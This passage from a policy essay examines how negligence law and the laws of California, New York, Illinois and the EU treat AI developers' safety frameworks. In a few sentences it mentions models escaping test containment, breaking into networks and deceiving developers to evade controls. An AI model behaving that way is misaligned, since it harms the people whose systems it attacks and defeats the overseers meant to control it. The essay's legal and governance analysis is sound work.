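Hand's remark about lagging went further than the case required, because by his own account there was no custom to overrule. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts have still applied the principle in fields from construction to software.

Not every judge has accepted, for every kind of victim, the rule that a court may overrule an industry's custom. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) discusses a 1993 case in which Judge Richard Posner called the rule "obviously sound" for people who have no dealings with the industry, but distinguished them from those who do. Customers can at least in principle pay more for a safer product, which gives an industry some reason to offer it. Most people harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have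 no such influence over AI developers. The argument for letting a court overrule custom is therefore strongest for the severe risks that safety frameworks cover.

Hand later expressed his way of weighing precautions as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge. A defendant is careless if

*B < P × L*

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that closer monitoring of a model would cost a developer $20 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $100 million, so the developer should pay for the monitoring even if none of its rivals do.

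Nobody could defend the 2% figure, because there is no agreed way to turn test results into probabilities of harm. Without a credible probability, a jury may well fall back on what other developers do, so custom could carry more weight in an AI case than Hand's principle suggests.

### Why departing from custom counts for more than following it

Evidence of industry custom helps plaintiffs more than defendants. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence". *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) goes further and describes a presumption of negligence that the defendant has to rebut. Proof that a defendant followed the custom carries less weight, because the victim can still argue that the custom was too lax.

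Hurwitz and Lu found a milder version of this asymmetry in the cases they surveyed. Following a standard was almost never conclusive, but failing to follow one was rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. The victim usually also had to show that the standard applied to the defendant and to the danger in question.

There is good reason to treat the common use of a precaution differently from its common omission. If most of an industry takes a precaution, it must be practical, and a company that leaves it out should be able to explain why. If nobody takes it, it may not work, but it may also be expensive, or nobody may have thought of it, or everyone may have copied a document that lacked it. A shared omission is evidence of good judgement only under the conditions that make any agreement good evidence, such as independent decisions and feedback on failure.

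A developer could match all of its rivals on containment during tests, which none of METR's nine elements requires, and still lose in court. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought a developer could plausibly be liable if its model wrote a computer worm during an evaluation and the worm escaped through a weakness in the company's containment and damaged millions of machines. If the developer argued that its test environment was typical of the industry, the victim could reply that restricted networks and live monitoring were old, available technology, much as radios were in 1928.

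### A developer that drops what its rivals keep

The asymmetry creates a risk for any company that removes an element from its framework. Suppose a developer deletes its condition for halting development while most of its rivals keep theirs. A year later it continues training a model it cannot secure, and the model breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital could use the rivals' frameworks to show that other companies considered such a condition practical, and Hand's comment about slack tug owners would fit the developer well. The hospital could also use the developer's own earlier framework to show that the company foresaw the danger and had once thought stopping was the right response.

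The hospital would still face several difficulties. A jury would have to judge the developer's conduct, and a company that drops a promise may keep taking the precaution. Anthropic, for example, kept its existing safeguards when it gave up its commitment to pause. The rivals' promises are also weaker evidence of a custom than their conduct would be, since few rivals have ever had to stop. Finally, the hospital would have to prove that the old condition would have applied to this model and prevented the attack. This was easy to show in Hand's case because other tugs had received the forecast and reached shelter.

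A developer that relied on a marginal-risk clause would be in a similar position. "Our competitor's model was no safer" is an argument from custom, and *The T.J. Hooper* is a strong answer to it. The developer might do better to argue causation, claiming that the attacker would have done the same damage with the competitor's model. That claim would depend on the facts of the attack, and it would be much weaker if the model had acted on its own.

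A company's departure from its own safety practice can also be evidence of negligence if it increases the risk, a point for which Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts case. But courts do not readily treat a published policy as a legal duty to strangers. They usually want proof that someone relied on the policy or that the company's conduct made the danger worse.

Companies have a reason to write their frameworks vaguely, because a promise to test every six months gives a victim a date to check, while a promise of "regular" tests does not. Being the only developer without a customary precaution is also risky, but that risk mostly encourages companies to include a section on each precaution and does much less to make those sections specific.

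### Standards that came before the accidents

Hurwitz and Lu argue that AI standards have come unusually early. With railways and cars, accidents came first, lawsuits exposed the weaknesses, and the industry wrote down better practices that courts later used to judge reasonable care. Custom deserves respect largely because it reflects what a trade has learned from accidents and lawsuits. AI developers and governments began writing standards before engineering practices were stable and before they had much experience of accidents, so their standards contain less of this learning for a court to respect.

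They therefore expect courts to use AI standards as evidence rather than as safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, an expert witness might use a framework to explain what a competent developer does before a release, or to show that a safeguard was feasible. The two sides would then dispute whether the standard fits the defendant and whether the expert applied it properly.

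For example, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla wanted to cite an engineering standard that sorts driving systems into levels of automation, to show that its system required the driver's full attention. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the standard as prejudicial. The judge allowed it, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

Timing will matter because frameworks change often. Courts are wary of using a later standard to prove what a company should have known earlier, but some accept it as evidence that a precaution was already feasible. Someone injured in 2025 might use a 2026 framework to show that a safeguard could have been built in time, but not that omitting it was unusual then.

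Whether common practice helps a developer also depends on the kind of claim. If a court treats an AI model as a product, the victim may be able to sue over a defective design, and in some states the developer's care is then irrelevant. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2023 that a manufacturer cannot defend a design against such a claim by showing that it complied with industry standards. A developer facing such a claim in Pennsylvania might not be allowed to tell the jury that its safeguards were typical.

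The survey is a reasonable guide to the questions courts ask, but it cannot show how often courts reach a given answer. It covers 107 cases found by searching a legal database, and Hurwitz and Lu say the collection is not comprehensive. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the parts that analyse the cases and apply them to AI, which Hurwitz and Lu then revised. Their main conclusion is easier to accept because it is consistent with the much older rule in *The T.J. Hooper*.

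A ruling on frameworks could take years. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used an AI companion, a federal court allowed key claims to proceed in May 2025. By January 2026 the parties had reportedly settled, so no higher court will use that case to decide what care an AI company owes. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable claims settle.

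### How voluntary standards gain legal force

Hurwitz and Lu may understate the force of voluntary standards. A framework can affect a developer's liability even without a statute. If a jury is likely to hold it against a developer for ignoring a common safeguard, that safeguard is already partly compulsory. Lawyers and insurers will advise companies to adopt it, and as more do, the rest will find it harder to refuse. Choi thinks well-made AI standards could help prove that a developer was unreasonable, and that following them could be persuasive evidence that it was reasonable.

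This objection is right about incentives and compatible with what Hurwitz and Lu found, because a standard can affect many companies' behaviour without ever deciding a case. That influence also makes the origin of the frameworks more important. If a practice spread because companies copied an untested guess, negligence law will now push the remaining companies to copy it too.

Some proposals would give common practice much more weight. Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers as they judge doctors, who are generally liable only if they depart from what their profession accepts. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought is also protected. Choi thinks this standard could suit AI because experts disagree and methods change quickly. Developers would have to explain their customs in open court, and juries could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct.

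Medicine is a doubtful model for AI, though. Doctors train for years to a common standard and need a licence that they can lose. AI engineers are not licensed, and Hurwitz and Lu think courts may defer to them less for this reason. Doctors also see how thousands of patients fare under different treatments, whereas developers have very little experience of the disasters their frameworks are meant to prevent. With only about a dozen companies in the field, a customary standard would let a handful of them decide what care they owe everyone else.

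Legislatures could instead protect companies that obtain a certificate. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Supporters of such plans argue that few developers would invite outside inspection without the legal certainty they would get in return.

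Precedents differ widely in how much they protect companies that meet federal standards. A Michigan law that the state's highest court upheld in 2003 protected makers of federally approved drugs from most product liability claims. Texas has a milder rule, which presumes that a company is not liable if it met certain federal standards but lets victims try to prove otherwise, as they did successfully in a 2021 case against Toyota.

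Whether certification gives a developer complete protection or only a presumption of reasonable care matters more than whether the protection is called a safe harbour. Complete protection would remove the reason to go beyond the certified standard, which might be out of date within months. With a presumption, a victim could still show that the certifier had missed an obvious danger, although the developer would hold most of the evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may shield companies that comply with regulation, but urge legislatures to be careful, partly because technology can change faster than regulators do. That advice applies even more to standards that companies write for themselves.

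Negligence law would not be enough for the worst cases, whatever rule courts adopted about custom. A company can pay only what it has, so it would pay no more for a disaster that did damage worth a hundred times its value than for one that just bankrupted it. Lawsuits are better suited to the smaller harms that might come first, such as a model breaking into one company's network.

### How custom can discourage better precautions

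If courts protect companies that follow common practice, they may penalise those that find something better. Parchomovsky and Stein give the example of a doctor who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries. It leaves 20 in every 1,000 patients with permanent damage, compared with 50 under the customary treatment, and costs the same. Yet doctors who use the customary treatment might defeat all 50 claims by pointing to custom, while the inventor might have to compensate all 20 of her injured patients.

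A developer could face the same problem if it replaced a customary safeguard. Suppose most companies train their models to refuse dangerous questions, but one instead removes the dangerous material from its training data. If someone misused its model anyway, that company would have to explain why it hadn't trained the model to refuse, as most others do. It could avoid much of this risk by using both methods, so the problem is worst when money or technical limits force a choice.

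Parchomovsky and Stein offer two remedies. Courts could stop giving custom any special status and just compare costs and benefits, or they could give a worthwhile innovation the same status as a custom. Both would be difficult to apply to AI because they require someone to show that the new precaution is better. Developers would have to rely on tests for this, without the counts of injured patients that doctors can use.

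Not all scholars think the problem is serious. *Torts v. Technology* (2016) argues that US law is fairly favorable to innovators, since it generally does not impose ruinous liability for risks that nobody could have known about. This argument is less reassuring for AI developers, whose own frameworks describe the severe risks in advance.

### When courts accept what firms have devised

Another danger is that judges come to treat a company's procedures as proof that it behaved well. The sociologists Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger described how this happened in US employment law in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). Employers' own idea of compliance helped define what the law required. Civil rights law prohibited discrimination but did not specify how employers had to comply. Personnel professionals promoted internal grievance procedures as protection against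 lawsuits, employers adopted them, and courts gradually came to accept them as a sign of fair treatment. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend some harassment claims partly by showing that they had a reasonable way for staff to complain.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues later tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time, and eventually some inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had the right procedures. Judges were more likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power.

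This is consistent with the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. A judge can tell the jury that custom is not conclusive and still be impressed by a company with a policy, a committee and an auditor, especially when the technical questions are hard. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since discrimination cases often depend on an employer's motives, while negligence concerns what a company did. But safety frameworks share the features that made grievance procedures persuasive. Specialists designed them, many companies have them, and they resemble the procedures of a regulator or a court.

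The governance sections are the most likely to have this effect. A developer could truthfully tell a court that an internal safety group had reviewed the model, that the board had received a report, and that an outside auditor had found the controls working. None of this would show that the safeguards were strong enough. A judge could test whether they were by asking how often the safety group had delayed a release, whether executives had ever overruled it, and how long an outside expert had needed to get past the misuse filters.

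## Whether the shared elements could become legal minimum requirements

A law on safety frameworks can require a developer to publish one, to follow the one it has published, or to reach a level of safety set by the law itself. Each of these duties is a legal minimum for every covered developer, but under the first two the company still decides how safe its models have to be. The American states that have legislated so far chose those two.

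### What California took from company practice

The California Legislature found in *SB 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It made frameworks compulsory for that reason, and did not find that they had made any model safer.

The main duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. These include five of the elements METR counted: capability thresholds, plus the four it found most often, which are deployment mitigations, weight security, accountability and updates. The list leaves out halting conditions, evaluation frequency and full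 capability elicitation, and so omits most of the elements that are expensive to carry out. It adds safety incidents, risks from a company's internal use of its models, and the use of outside standards.

The law refers most directly to common practice where it requires a company to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It does not define an industry consensus or require anyone to adopt it, so a company could comply by explaining why it had rejected the Frontier Model Forum's advice. That advice would become binding only if the company committed to it in its own framework, because breaking that framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. The consensus may also come largely from the companies that the law covers, since several of them founded the Forum.

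The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The bill's text allows both. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't need official approval.

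Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document with legal requirements in mind, separate from their better-known voluntary frameworks. A company with both documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them may carry no penalty.

The law is stricter than some of the frameworks in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot cite a rival model that gives the same answers as grounds for saying its own model poses no catastrophic risk under the law. It can still include a marginal-risk clause in its framework that promises weaker safeguards when a rival's are weak.

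### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law. The amending bill, published in January (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats almost word for word California's finding about best practice and its ten subjects. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, which might make a vague framework easier to challenge. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and lets a state office write further rules on reporting and publication. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

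Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The audits begin in 2028 and test whether a company has complied with the law's framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documentation that developers write themselves to independent verification. The audits are a real addition, but an auditor who checks compliance may have no reason to object if a company promised too little.

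The EU's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them against cyberattack. CSIS points out that the Act gives no details about how to do any of this. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories commit, for example, to using outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts.

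| Law or code | Publish a framework | Follow it | Reach a set level of safety | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Optional, but the company must describe its approach |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, in detail | Yes | No | Optional, but the company must describe its approach |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, possibly in summary | Yes, for signatories | General duty to reduce risk, with thresholds that companies set | Required, with two exceptions |

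Complying with the California or New York law does not protect a developer from a negligence claim, because both laws add to the developer's existing legal duties.

### What legislators dropped

All nine texts that CSIS compared included the same four basic measures, among them publishing a framework and reducing risks. More demanding provisions appeared in far fewer of the texts.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed the full shutdown of a dangerous model, including copies and modified versions. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included similar provisions.

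An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from deploying models that posed too much risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised that version as a better example for legislation than California's law because it also required reasonable safeguards. New York removed the ban from the final text.

In 2025 a California Assembly committee added a requirement for annual outside audits to SB 53, starting in 2030. The committee explained in its earlier analysis that the delay would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement. New York also dropped its requirement for an outside auditor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

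California also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered its maximum for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

Some of the cuts changed what officials will learn. California's final law requires a company to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, companies would not have had to report most of the break-ins by models under test in the summer of 2026, because nobody was hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law could therefore leave unreported many near misses that the industry could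 learn from before a disaster.

### Whether the surviving measures are sound or only acceptable

The record mostly suggests that legislators dropped measures because of opposition rather than because the measures did not work, which makes the surviving text weaker evidence of good practice. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and listed the loss of the audits first among the changes. The opponents included several technology industry groups, although Anthropic supported the bill. CSIS likewise thinks that bans on deployment disappeared because of industry opposition and a concern that they were too prescriptive and burdensome.

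Some of the stronger provisions also drew reasonable objections. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk is hard to apply when there is no agreed way to measure the risk. The drafters could reply that negligence law has always relied on what is reasonable, but a developer would learn what the word meant only after a court had ruled.

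The treatment of audits is the best evidence that an element's survival in legislation depended on politics. California and New York left audits out of the laws they passed in 2025. Illinois legislators approved them in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Political support had grown in the intervening months, perhaps because models such as Mythos had made the dangers more concrete, but research in that time had not shown that audits make frontier models safer.

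The similarity of the state laws adds little to the evidence, because legislators copied one another. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which New York and a bill in Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. The three states' nearly identical lists of subjects are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. The surviving measures may be useful as well as acceptable to industry, but their usefulness needs separate evidence.

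### The case for writing them into law

Supporters of codifying the shared elements argue that it would put competitors on equal terms. A developer that spends money on testing is at a disadvantage if its rivals can skip the tests, and voluntary promises do not bind companies that never made them. Even Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry's proposals, agrees with Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he calls the current race among largely unregulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

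How equal the terms are depends on which companies the law covers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that SB 53 effectively sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. But CSIS, using outside estimates from May 2026, counted only three models above the law's computing threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI. About fifteen more were above the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. These estimates are uncertain, and Anthropic has written a compliance document for SB 53 though none of its models were among the three. But a company that trains its models efficiently could stay below a computing threshold while its models become more dangerous.

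A law could also stop companies from weakening their promises. California's law does part of this, because a developer can no longer quietly ignore its published framework, but a fixed requirement would do more. If the law had required every developer to have a condition for halting development, Anthropic could not have dropped its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026, just by publishing a new version of its framework and explaining why.

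Codifying common practice would also add little work for most of the companies, because they already follow it. California accepts the system card that a developer publishes with a new model as its mandatory transparency report, if the card contains the required information. But this overlap also weakens the argument for codifying, since a rule that everyone already follows will not change much. It will mostly affect companies that would otherwise publish nothing, and how much outsiders can find out.

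That second effect is the main reason to require disclosure before anyone knows which practices work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the choice between regulating too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own practices while requiring them to disclose the evidence for those practices. Government bodies can then verify companies' claims and use the evidence to write better rules.

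This argument can hold even if the current frameworks are unsound, but only if someone verifies them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify them, and will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues also think the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Illinois's audits address part of this weakness.

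### The case against

A statute can lock in a method that nobody has tested. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's April 2026 threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, the law would have contained wording that Anthropic replaced in May. This danger is greater for federal law than for state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that changing a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement, so it wants an agency to be able to update which developers the law covers and what their frameworks must contain.

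Codifying common practice could also favour the companies that shaped it. In The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objects to leaving a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of AI safety. Cohere has an obvious commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable. METR found only four of its nine elements in Cohere's framework and all nine in Anthropic's. A law requiring all nine would therefore create much more new work for Cohere than for Anthropic, even though Cohere's current framework may suit its business well.

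A duty to disclose would be less of a problem for such a company, because the company could explain why its risks differ. A revenue threshold like California's would also exempt small developers. Cohere's objection is strongest against a fixed technical rule modelled on one competitor's methods. Karpf has a related concern about Amodei's proposals for regulation, since Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He favours regulation but does not think the industry should be trusted to police itself.

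The group of people who advise on these laws is also small. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and that a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar had also helped lead the state report that preceded SB 53. Another author now works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports. These connections are a reason to consult more people before turning an industry practice into law, although they are not evidence of biased analysis, and people with the necessary expertise are scarce.

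Finally, a legal requirement to publish a safety framework can make publication look like evidence of safety. A court might read California's phrase "industry best practice" as an official judgement that the frameworks work, although the legislature had only noted that companies publish them. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the White House accord of September 2026, arguing that it turned self-regulation into state policy without giving any public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A legislature could reduce this risk by stating that publishing a framework does not show that a model is safe.

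### Which kind of duty each element could support

Agreement among developers can justify a stronger duty where they had independent reasons to adopt a practice, could find out when it failed, and do much the same thing under the same heading. A duty to disclose needs the least agreement, because outsiders can learn from a company's rule even if the rule is bad. The table gives a rough judgement of the strongest duty that agreement alone could support for each of METR's elements.

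| Element | Strongest duty | Why agreement does not support more |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | A fixed level for basic measures, such as encryption and restricted access | There is no public record of whether the strictest measures stop state hackers |
| Deployment mitigations | A process: test safeguards against skilled attackers before release | The strength of the safeguards varies too much |
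| Full capability elicitation | A process: record the tools, number of attempts and computing budget behind each result | Only seven companies promised it, and the tests can themselves be dangerous |
| Evaluation frequency | A process: test before release and before wide internal use | Companies do not agree on an interval |
| Accountability | A process: name a responsible reviewer and have outsiders check compliance | Nobody has measured how review affects decisions |
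| Update policy | A process: review the framework yearly and explain any changes | The promise costs too little to be good evidence |
| Capability thresholds | Disclosure | Companies differ on baselines, severity and consequences |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Disclosure, including who can override them | Many are vague, and few have been used |
| Conditions for halting development | Disclosure | Four companies had none, and Anthropic has since dropped its own |

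Weight security is the best candidate for a fixed requirement. CSIS found security measures in every text it compared except the legislative proposal that Anthropic published in 2025. Yet California only requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. A legislature could require the basic measures now and leave the stricter ones to an agency that could inspect them confidentially. It could also require companies to report any theft of weights promptly, even if no one was hurt.

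For deployment mitigations, the law could require a test without setting a pass mark. Every developer would have to let skilled attackers try to get past its safeguards and publish how long they took. Customers and regulators could compare the results, and a legislature might eventually have enough evidence to choose a minimum. Developers should likewise have to publish how many attempts they made to elicit a capability, because a low score after ten attempts is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than a low score after a thousand.

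Capability thresholds are harder to turn into a legal minimum because the companies mostly agree on having them, and their existing documents contain no common level that a law could adopt. A law could reasonably require a developer to state its thresholds, its baseline and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The shared cyber test proposed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* might provide a fixed level later, but lawmakers would have to justify that level by the test's results rather than by how many companies had adopted it.

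A law need not be based on agreement among developers. Governments set limits for aircraft and medicines without waiting for every manufacturer to accept them, and a legislature could ban the release of certain models because the possible harm is so large, though it would have to defend the ban on those grounds. A law that copied only the shared elements would also leave out containment during testing. California's ten subjects come somewhat closer to covering this, since a developer must address the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight.

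### What the federal proposals would make binding

The most developed bipartisan proposal in Congress in mid-2026 was a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. CSIS found that its section on frontier AI used the same core elements as the state laws. It would also have had licensed verification organisations audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026), and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. If the federal duties had turned out to be too weak, states could not have strengthened them during that time.

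Anthropic has asked more of Congress. It backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei argues that transparency is no longer enough, The Decoder reports. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, developers would have to test for four risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to an agency that could act on the results. The proposal combines a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, with thresholds for a company's revenue or research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for developers to protect their weights against threats from inside and outside the company, and to test their defences regularly.

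*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) extended these ideas to development. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

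These proposals would restore some of the limits that Anthropic stopped promising to observe alone, this time as binding rules for everyone. This is consistent with its argument that one company gains little by pausing while its rivals continue. It also supports the view that some companies would accept more as law than they include in their voluntary texts. But other developers do not want the same rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of five companies in early November.

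| Company | Outside checks | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | A new agency could block a release |
| OpenAI | Independent audits in every state law | No stated position on whether the government's testing centre should have it |
| Google | Annual audits, which would at first check whether a company followed its own process | Developers would certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision |
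| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | Testing as part of licensing | A regulator would license models |
| Meta | None mentioned | Rejects review before release |

Four of the five companies would accept a binding outside check, but they disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. The published frameworks are divided in much the same way, since every company accepts some form of accountability but far fewer accept a firm halting condition. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. It would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

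A proposal can also require a test without giving it much force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal plan for compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if CAISI missed a deadline. The test would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines. The institute suggests that the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

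An AI agency with the power to block a release would have to decide whether a model posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" without an agreed way to estimate that risk. Amodei compares this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft, but aircraft inspectors can rely on measured failure rates. The agency could still act in clear cases, for example if a model broke into well-defended networks in every test and its developer had no working safeguards. In closer cases it would have to use its own judgement, and a company whose release it blocked would probably challenge the decision in court.

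*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests they could pass a bill, though the White House might resist it. An audit requirement probably has a better chance of becoming law than a power to block releases, because Illinois has already enacted one and most of the leading companies say they would accept some outside check. Congress would still have to decide whether auditors should judge a developer's safeguards or only check that the company had kept its own promises.
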